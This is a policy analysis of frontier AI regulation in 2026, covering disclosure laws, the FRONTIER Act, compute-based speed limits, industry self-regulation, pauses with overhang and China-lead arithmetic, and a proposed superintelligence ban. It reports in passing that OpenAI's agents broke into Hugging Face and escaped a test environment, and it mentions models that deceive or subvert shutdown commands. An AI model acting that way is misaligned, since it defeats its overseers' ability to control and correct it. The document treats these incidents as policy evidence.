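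The enforcement record is too short to show whether these laws change what developers do. The Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and New York's law had not yet taken effect in December. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in shows that requiring disclosure isn't enough to prevent such attacks, but it doesn't show that SB 53 failed, because disclosure laws aren't designed to stop them.

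The laws also have gaps where companies use models internally. The European duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, so they are a weak check on models kept for its own research. California requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. But they must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so they might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of death or injury.

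A company can also follow the wording of a disclosure law without revealing much. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks this shows that a company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real" if it needs to. SB 53 may encourage this because it requires a large developer to obey the framework it publishes, which gives the company a reason to promise less in the document that a court can enforce.

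More detailed requirements would leave less room for evasion, but they could direct effort to the wrong risks. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this with its own voluntary policies, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks aren't covered. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

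### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Trahan, a Democrat, among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in committee.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers of requirements. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and a yearly independent audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verifier with access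 to their unredacted records at any time.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use, which would amount to a short compulsory pause for one developer. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days, renewable only if the Secretary found that the danger remained.

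The verifiers would also judge whether a developer had reduced its catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines this as the level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Jones's planner faces essentially the same question, and the answer depends heavily on how much the decision-maker values extra consumption and longer lives. Two honest verifiers could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to approve it. Congress could avoid this by setting a maximum risk itself.

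The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a quarter as many in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without being subject to the law.

The ordinary fines may also be too small. The top tier starts at revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would take less than a quarter of the revenue of a developer at that threshold. A company might pay the fine for a few weeks if breaking a rule let it release a valuable model first. The penalty for defying an emergency order is a stronger deterrent, at $10 million a day plus criminal liability for willful violations.

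Anthropic has proposed a milder bill to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents companies had disclosed by November had caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. To use the power before a disaster, the government would have to persuade a judge that something much worse than any of these incidents was about to happen.

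Limiting who can stop a model may nonetheless be justified. CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June 2026. Requiring written findings and court review can protect a developer from officials who want to punish it for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act is meant to provide the same protection by making the emergency order the only way a federal official can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

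Anthropic's October draft bill would have overridden some state laws, including rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting. In a November essay, Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Unless Anthropic has since changed its draft, the bill it gave to lawmakers would leave states less freedom than he recommended.

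*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block models, and override state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would instead have a federal standards agency write the safety standards, with audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

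### A speed limit and a measure of intelligence

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before anyone can fly in them. His November essay goes further and lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is the most unusual because it would apply to a model the public may never use.

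Under this rule, a company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. The wait would give people time to study each model before the company used it to help build the next.

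If a generation normally took 120 days, the full wait would slow development by 33% to 43%, compared with about 10% for Anthropic's own 14-day version. But a company could improve one model continuously and claim that it had never trained a new one. The law would have to define a new model by how much its capabilities had changed, and inspectors would need access to the company's records of which models its researchers used.

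OpenAI proposes limits based on capability, under which a developer would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that came next. If the model always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, and at one in five it would be 5.

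Perplexity measures the model itself, whereas a compute threshold measures only what went into it, so a more efficient training method would not hide a capable model. But companies would have to use the same test text and count words in the same way for their figures to be comparable. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A dangerous improvement could therefore leave perplexity unchanged, which may be why OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside it.

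OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This is a sensible place to start, since most other safeguards depend on noticing misbehaviour. But a developer that wants to proceed has an incentive to choose an easy test, so an independent body would have to choose the tests and keep some of them secret.

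### Could the industry write its own binding rules?

Financial regulation offers a possible answer to slow legislatures. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Every brokerage has to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises the rules. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI in July 2026. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported the same month that the Trump administration was considering the idea.

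Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervising agency and require frontier developers to join a self-regulatory body under it. The existing Frontier Model Forum could become that body. The body might require extra tests for any model that scored above a set level on biological risk, and suspend a model whose developer skipped them. Small rule changes could take effect immediately, as they do at FINRA, where the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

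The FRONTIER Act would move more slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum standards, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. Three generations of models could appear in that time if each took 120 days. Thomas's proposed body could not start work until a law was passed, so it would speed up later changes to the rules much more than the first set of rules.

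A law would also settle the antitrust problem. Congress authorised FINRA, and Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) explains that an AI equivalent would need similar authority to protect its members from accusations of forming a cartel. Hassabis suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown, which would be legally risky for companies to arrange among themselves.

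The main objection is regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, but an AI body might have only a dozen, and Thomas would give each of them a seat on the board. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told CNBC that a small group of companies shouldn't set the rules for everyone. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts only a narrow role for such bodies, alongside public oversight.

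Thomas replies that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. Having few members would also make each easier to watch. He wants independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers. FINRA's history partly supports the idea that governments can repair these bodies, since the SEC required more varied boards after a price scandal in 1994. But the SEC acted after the damage had occurred, and AI regulators might not have the chance to learn from a first catastrophe.

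The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the regulator's design will largely decide how well it works. The most important choice may be whether the supervising agency can impose a rule that the member companies have rejected. If the agency can only approve or refuse what they propose, companies that all want weak rules can propose only weak ones.

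### What compliance costs, and who pays

Overly strict rules can also benefit incumbents by keeping new competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, makes this objection to Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that rules only companies with large legal teams can meet would let the leading laboratories "close the club behind them".

The cost of paperwork and testing under frontier rules is unlikely to have that effect, since, as Thomas notes, frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build. As a rough guide to the cost of a large regulator, FINRA's yearly budget is $1.3 billion, which would be about $108 million each if split equally among a dozen developers. That would add about 3% to the AI development spending of a company in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, which spends at least $3.3 billion a year. It would add about a third for a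 company that only just qualified for the middle tier, so fees should rise with a company's size.

A modest improvement in safety would justify even $1.3 billion a year. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, that spending would be worthwhile for Americans alone if it lowered their risk of extinction by about one in 2.6 million each year.

The frontier rules would not cover most small firms. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would apply only to companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. Baker Botts also expects the proposed requirements to influence contracts with AI suppliers, so smaller companies might still bear some of the cost as customers.

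Rules for ordinary AI products affect far more small firms than frontier rules do. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance for a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study estimated that setting up a new quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A large company may already have one and can spread its cost over many products, but a start-up with a single product can't. These forecasts were for systems such as software that ranks job applicants, so they give little idea of what frontier rules would cost.

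Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, is a warning about such burdens. Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The comparison is limited because the GDPR applies to firms of every size, while most of the frontier proposals exempt small developers. Apps are also far cheaper to build than frontier models, so a fixed legal cost is more likely to make an app unprofitable.

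A shortage of verifiers could harm competition more than their fees. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the newsletter writer amuse imagines a city where only three firms can inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. New AI companies might similarly run out of money while waiting for a verifier. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly government report on the market for verifiers, and only the largest developers would need a verifier. But a company that grew quickly could join that group before enough verifiers existed.

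Delay also keeps the benefits of advanced AI from the public. Under the break-even rule, with a 10% risk of catastrophe and a yearly loss of 3%, holding back all those benefits for 90 days would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. A nine-month queue would have to lower it by about two points, but waiting for an inspection does not make anyone safer. Paying for enough qualified inspectors could therefore be one of the cheapest ways to improve a testing law.

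## What would a temporary pause achieve, and what would it cost?

A temporary pause is meant to give safety research and government time to catch up. Unlike a mandatory test, which delays a model only until it passes, a pause would also stop companies whose models have passed every test. Anyone designing a pause has to decide which activities stop, who must stop, how long the pause lasts and what ends it.

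### Two letters, three years apart

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The pause would not have covered AI research in general or products already on sale, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

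The proposal had two gaps. Nobody knows exactly how powerful a model will be before training it, so a law would have needed a substitute measure, such as the computing power used in training. The signatories also wanted the new rules to make AI safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but they didn't say who would decide when the rules had met that standard.

No pause followed. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

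On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives also signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

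| | March 2023 letter | July 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing yet |
| Who must stop | All laboratories | Eventually, frontier developers in several countries |
| How long | At least six months | Not stated |
| What ends it | Not stated, though new safety rules should be ready | Not stated |
| Who acts first | Laboratories, then governments if they refuse | The US government |

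The narrower request won support that the 2023 letter never had. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman said that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" itself against new capabilities. But in an early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, and no xAI staff had.

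The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories also disagree with each other. One OpenAI employee promised to fight any permanent pause, while another thought an indefinite ban might soon be necessary. The letter is therefore good evidence that influential insiders want a way to slow AI development, but it does little to show that they would agree on when to use it.

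Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours much stronger limits, thought the wording was too soft. He says some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20%, while others put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it immediately.

### What has to stop

What a pause stops can matter more than how long it lasts. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project modelled a six-week delay to pretraining, like Anthropic's, while other research continued. They estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

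They estimate a much larger effect from Amodei's proposed speed limit, with its 60-to-90-day wait. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle estimates from wide ranges, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The group also favours a pause, so its figures need independent checking. But the difference between the two results makes sense, because a company that postpones one training run can keep improving its methods in the meantime.

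A failed safety test could also trigger a pause, as *Coordinated Pausing* proposes. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing on what counts as "sufficiently dangerous" would be harder. Lifland expects endless disputes over such judgments, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He would prefer a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research, which inspectors can measure without agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

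### What would researchers do with the time?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

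Amodei uses this argument to support pacing but opposes a pause. The argument also supports a pause, since both pacing and a pause would give researchers more time with models like today's.

In September 2023, members of the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate about pausing AI. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, made one of the strongest cases against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that safety researchers would have to test their ideas on models no better than GPT-4, that capabilities might jump suddenly when the pause ended, and that development would continue in secret or move to countries with weaker rules.

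Her point about research is less persuasive now than it was in 2023. During a pause in 2027, researchers would have plenty to study in models that have broken into other companies' systems. These models can also help with the research. Mowshowitz quotes one commenter who thought slowing down was pointless until he saw how much AI agents sped up the best safety researchers.

Belrose is still right that nobody can study a model that doesn't exist. One Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. More time with today's models might produce such a test, but those models might not have the problem researchers need to find. The blogger Scott Alexander, summarising the 2023 debate, used the term "surgical pause" for a halt that begins when models are capable enough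 to help with safety research but not yet too dangerous. If Amodei is right, that moment may have arrived, though there is no agreed way to recognise it.

A harder objection is that nobody has a good plan for using the pause. Lifland, who expects the work to take many years, calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". Under the break-even rule, a two-year halt would have to lower a 10% risk of catastrophe by about 5.6 percentage points if the loss from delay is 3% a year, or by 1.5 points if it is 0.8%. Halving the risk would lower it by 5 points, which is slightly too little at the higher rate of loss but more than enough at the lower one. Amodei's "greatly reduce" could mean a larger or smaller reduction than that. Before stopping, companies could at least publish what they intend to study and how many staff they will move to safety work, so that outsiders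 can judge whether they used the time well.

### Overhang

Even if training stops, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding better methods. This creates an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and ideas that developers can use all at once when the pause ends.

Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold each year and better methods triple what developers can achieve with each unit of it, rates close to recent estimates. A developer's effective computing power then grows 12-fold a year. If it normally trains a new model every six months, each has about 3.5 times as much as the last, but if it pauses for a year, its next model has 12 times as much. Nobody has had a chance to study the model it would have trained in between, so problems that would have appeared in that model may first appear in a much more capable one.

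In this example the pause doesn't delay the more capable model, because without a pause the developer would also have reached 12 times today's level after a year. The pause helps only if people do more safety work during that year than they otherwise would have, and this extra work is more useful than the chance to study the model that the pause prevented.

The outcome is better if the pause also slows the growth of hardware or methods.

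| During a one-year pause | Jump to the next model | Delay remaining when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and methods improve as usual | 12 times | None |
| Methods improve as usual, hardware doesn't grow | 3 times | About 7 months |
| Methods improve at half the usual rate, hardware doesn't grow | 1.7 times | About 9 months |
| Neither improves | None | 12 months |

A limit on hardware works only if factories don't stockpile chips to deliver when the pause ends. Investors might buy fewer chips if developers couldn't train with them, but developers also need chips to serve customers, and could switch many of those chips to training later. Methods would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers often need large experiments to test whether an idea works. This is a reason to include those experiments in the pause.

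A gradual restart is another way to avoid the sudden jump. Suppose that after the pause each model may have only 3.5 times the effective computing power of the last, with three months between models for testing. The developer reaches 3.5 times today's level at month 12, 12 times at month 15 and 42 times at month 18. Researchers can study every step. But the developer would also have reached 42 times at month 18 without a pause, so the delay has disappeared by then. If regulators want to keep some of the delay, they have to limit the pace after the pause as well.

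### Leakage and the lead over China

A pause in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch counts from public release, but American companies often keep their best models private for months beforehand, so ChinaTalk's writer adds two months. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so these figures also roughly indicate how far open-weight models trail.

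The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that without American help, Chinese laboratories would be about 13 months behind the top American ones, which have about 16 times as much computing power. In the overhang example, effective computing power grows 12-fold a year, so a 16-fold increase also takes about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers close half of this gap through distillation, which means training on the output of American models.

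If every American developer paused and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, the Chinese developers would catch up in seven to nine months. Without new American models to learn from, they would probably take longer, perhaps 13 or 14 months. A six-month American pause would therefore probably leave the United States ahead, but a two-year pause probably wouldn't, unless China also paused or tighter chip controls slowed it down.

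American developers can give up a good deal of computing power and keep most of their lead, because each further advance takes several times as much computing power as the last. At the same growth rate, a developer that gave up half of its computing power would fall back by a little over three months, plus any time lost by running fewer experiments. A cap on computing power could therefore last longer than a complete halt before China caught up.

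American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If this lasts, the United States could pause for longer. But Chinese developers can still copy the visible actions of American coding models, and coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

Within the United States, a pause would have to cover only a few companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier so thoroughly that others will struggle to catch up. Catching up would be easier if these two paused and Google, Meta and xAI didn't. A law would therefore have to cover every company able to reach the frontier during the pause, not just those already there.

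The politics are less favourable to a pause than the numbers are. President Trump replied to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Beijing described calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

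Beijing's reaction is a reason to doubt this plan, but it isn't a fair test of it. Amodei had proposed a slowdown that preserved the American lead, and had called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" to the world. China might respond differently to a halt that put the American lead at risk. Amodei notes that the two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds.

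### Delayed benefits and idle machines

A pause may do the most harm by delaying medical progress. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one in ten of these deaths, a one-year delay would result in about six million more deaths. A pause that lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.08 percentage points would save as many people on average, even counting only those alive today.

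This estimate assumes that the benefits arrive a full year late, but doctors and scientists could keep using existing models under a pause like the one proposed in 2023. If overhang lets developers catch up quickly, the pause delays both the cures and the dangers only slightly. The design that best prevents overhang therefore also delays the benefits most, and it can be worthwhile only if researchers use the time well.

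A pause also leaves some expensive equipment idle. For example, a data centre that costs $10 billion and lasts five years loses about $2 billion in value each year. If its owner could use three-quarters of it to serve customers during a pause, the idle quarter would cost about $500 million a year. Demand might not be large enough for every developer to do this at once. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose money from a slowdown, but points out that their customers' spending wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese developers.

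### A pause button for computing power

The July signatories asked for tools that could slow frontier AI development. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a set of such tools, called a Compute Pause Button, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. One of them belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. Because chips are easier to track than ideas, they propose preventing large training runs by cutting off the computing power.

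The system combines several controls. Limits built into chips would restrict what their owners could train. A global registry would track chip production and sales, and cloud companies would check who was renting large amounts of computing power and why. Export controls would limit who could buy chips, and production quotas would limit how many could be made. The paper argues that each control needs clear rules, someone to enforce them and a separate way to check compliance.

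With offline licensing, a regulator could start a pause by no longer renewing the licences of chips in large clusters. Each licence lets a chip perform a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Once the chip has used them up, it shuts down or slows severely until the regulator renews its licence. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses about 2.6 × 10²¹ in a month, so a developer that wanted to train a model with 10²⁵ operations in a month would need licences for about 3,900 such chips. The chips don't need an internet connection, because their owners can load new licences by hand.

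| Control | Time needed, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing through a software update | Within a year | Skilled owners could tamper with it or forge licences |
| Limits on connections between chips | Less than a year | Developers can spread training across separate clusters |
| Tamper-proof caps on operations | Several years | Developers can split one large run into many small ones |
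| Locked model weights | One to five years | The developer can still misuse its own model |

The controls that could be ready soonest are the easiest to get around. Limits on connections between computers already look less useful, because Google DeepMind researchers have trained models across distant computers with about a hundredth of the usual communication. A pause in 2027 would have to rely on software licences, cloud companies and inspectors. These might stop a public company with many employees, but not a determined government.

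Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. At the growth rates in the overhang example, if nobody could use more computing power than today, a dangerous model that was five years away would still arrive after about 11 years. Six extra years would be valuable, but to block that model permanently, regulators would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the limit regularly, using tests of what models can do with less computing power.

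A limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 10²³ within four years. That is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. Inspectors would then have to watch many more companies and universities, not just a few frontier developers.

### Would a pause ever end?

In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, Matthew Barnett feared that a campaign for a short pause could produce one that never ended (*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*). He also feared that keeping such a pause in place would require increasingly intrusive worldwide control as AI became cheaper to build.

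OpenAI's pauses in 2026 ended within weeks, but they were voluntary, so we can learn little from them about Barnett's fear. The campaigners' demands are better evidence for it. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has about 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition until development has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

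How long a legal pause lasts depends heavily on what happens if legislators do nothing. Suppose a pause continues until regulators agree that AI is safe, and there is a 30% chance each year that they will. It would last 3.3 years on average, with a 17% chance of lasting more than five. If the pause instead expired after a year unless legislators voted to renew it, supporters would have to make their case again each time. But companies could wait for the deadline instead of solving the safety problem, and a deadlocked legislature could let the pause lapse while the danger remained. A short pause that requires a renewal vote is better for anyone who fears a permanent halt more than an early restart.

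In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. If he wouldn't, his main objection is that nobody can enforce a pause, and better verification tools could change his mind.

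## What would a ban require, and could it be enforced?

Legislators who want a ban must decide which AI systems are too dangerous ever to build, whereas a pause can temporarily stop all work above some level without that decision. They must also describe the forbidden systems clearly enough for developers to know what is illegal and for inspectors to step in before anyone builds one.

### What the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid

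Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence when he announced his plan on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month, he and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would ban building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as a system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could plan and carry out an attack that destroyed humanity or left it powerless.

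The bill would also forbid some lesser capabilities. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Casar listed "AI building AI", models that could help someone design a nuclear or biological weapon, and models that deceive people or try to escape human control.

The separate freeze on advanced AI covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold above which the European Union applies extra duties. Until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (further train a finished model) such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard. The threshold is low for a frontier developer, since a cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it in about 28 hours.

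After the freeze, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and federal approval before releasing a model. It would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology to be destroyed. Sanders says he modelled the penalties on laws against developing nuclear weapons.

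Two parts of the freeze need more work. First, the president would choose the department's secretary, so an administration that disliked AI could prolong the freeze by leaving posts empty, and one that disliked the freeze could fill them quickly and write weak rules. Second, a rule against modifying large models would, if taken literally, stop developers from fixing a dangerous flaw in a model already in use by retraining it. It would also stop many of the experiments that safety researchers want more time to run. Congress could exempt repairs and safety research, but inspectors would then have to judge whether a change made a model safer or just more capable.

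### Would existing models be illegal?

Casar promised that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." The reported wording makes this less certain because it leaves unclear which humans a system has to beat. If a regulator tested a model on 100 kinds of mental work, it might beat a typical adult at 70 but the best specialists at only 20. That model would be superintelligent if the standard were a typical adult, but well short of it if the standard were the best specialists. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was wider, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

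The list of lesser capabilities is more likely to cover existing models. OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment in July, and METR thought that AI assistance explained much of the increase in Anthropic's development speed. If "AI building AI" means any substantial help with AI research, the ban would probably already cover the leading models. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes the target more narrowly, as models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. No company is known to have such a model.

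The sponsors may intend developers to repair existing models instead of withdrawing them. Their press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. This approach would keep Casar's promise only if developers know how to remove those capabilities from models already in use.

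Critics think the definition is a fatal weakness. Raus (2026) argues in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that no technical, scientific or legal test can show when a model has become superintelligent, and that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving at all. He is right that the freeze would do this, at least for models above the threshold. After the freeze, the effect would depend on where the department drew the line. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* similarly notes that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities had gone too far. According to the bill tracker Congress Docket, another Senate bill, S. 2938, includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods in its definition of superintelligence and sets its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

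Unclear definitions do more harm when the penalties are severe. A researcher who thinks a project has a 5% chance of leading to a 20-year sentence faces an expected sentence of one year, and may abandon work that is probably legal. Limiting the offence to reckless conduct protects people who had no reason to see a danger, but it may not protect frontier researchers, who know that nobody can fully predict what a new model will be able to do.

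Raus would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and other harmful conduct. Like liability, this works only after the harm has occurred and only if someone is left to punish.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants a narrower ban that covers only superintelligence. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. This describes the danger well, but a developer may not know whether it can control a system until after training it. A ban therefore needs a criterion that inspectors can measure earlier.

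### An agreement that inspectors could check

The usual substitute is computing power. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training above a set compute threshold. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses) describes its main parts in *The Closing Window* (2026). People could keep using existing models, because the agreement would restrict training but not inference (running a finished model).

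| Part of the agreement | How inspectors could check it | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No training above the threshold | Monitoring devices that tell training from inference, cameras, on-site inspectors | Tamper with the devices, or split training across small clusters that nobody monitors |
| All larger clusters of chips in monitored data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records | Keep smuggled or stockpiled chips, or hide them at military sites |
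| Tracking of new chips | Checks at the few factories and suppliers that make them | Set up new production, which would be slow and hard to hide |
| Limits on research that would undermine the threshold | Regular interviews with researchers | Run a classified programme, or have AI systems do the research |

Chip production is the easiest part to check. A handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment. New chip-making processes have taken decades to mature.

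Chips already sold are much harder to find. Smuggled chips may leave no sales records, and a state that expects a ban could secretly stockpile them. Even an honest state would have to convince its rivals that it is hiding nothing, but few armed forces would want foreign inspectors in their data centres.

An example shows how much the size of a hidden stock matters. Suppose a state hides 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take them about 116 days. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the site in any given year, they have only a 20% chance of finding it before the run ends. With 100 hidden chips, the run would take more than three years, and the inspectors' chance would rise to 89%. (In practice the larger site would be somewhat easier to find.)

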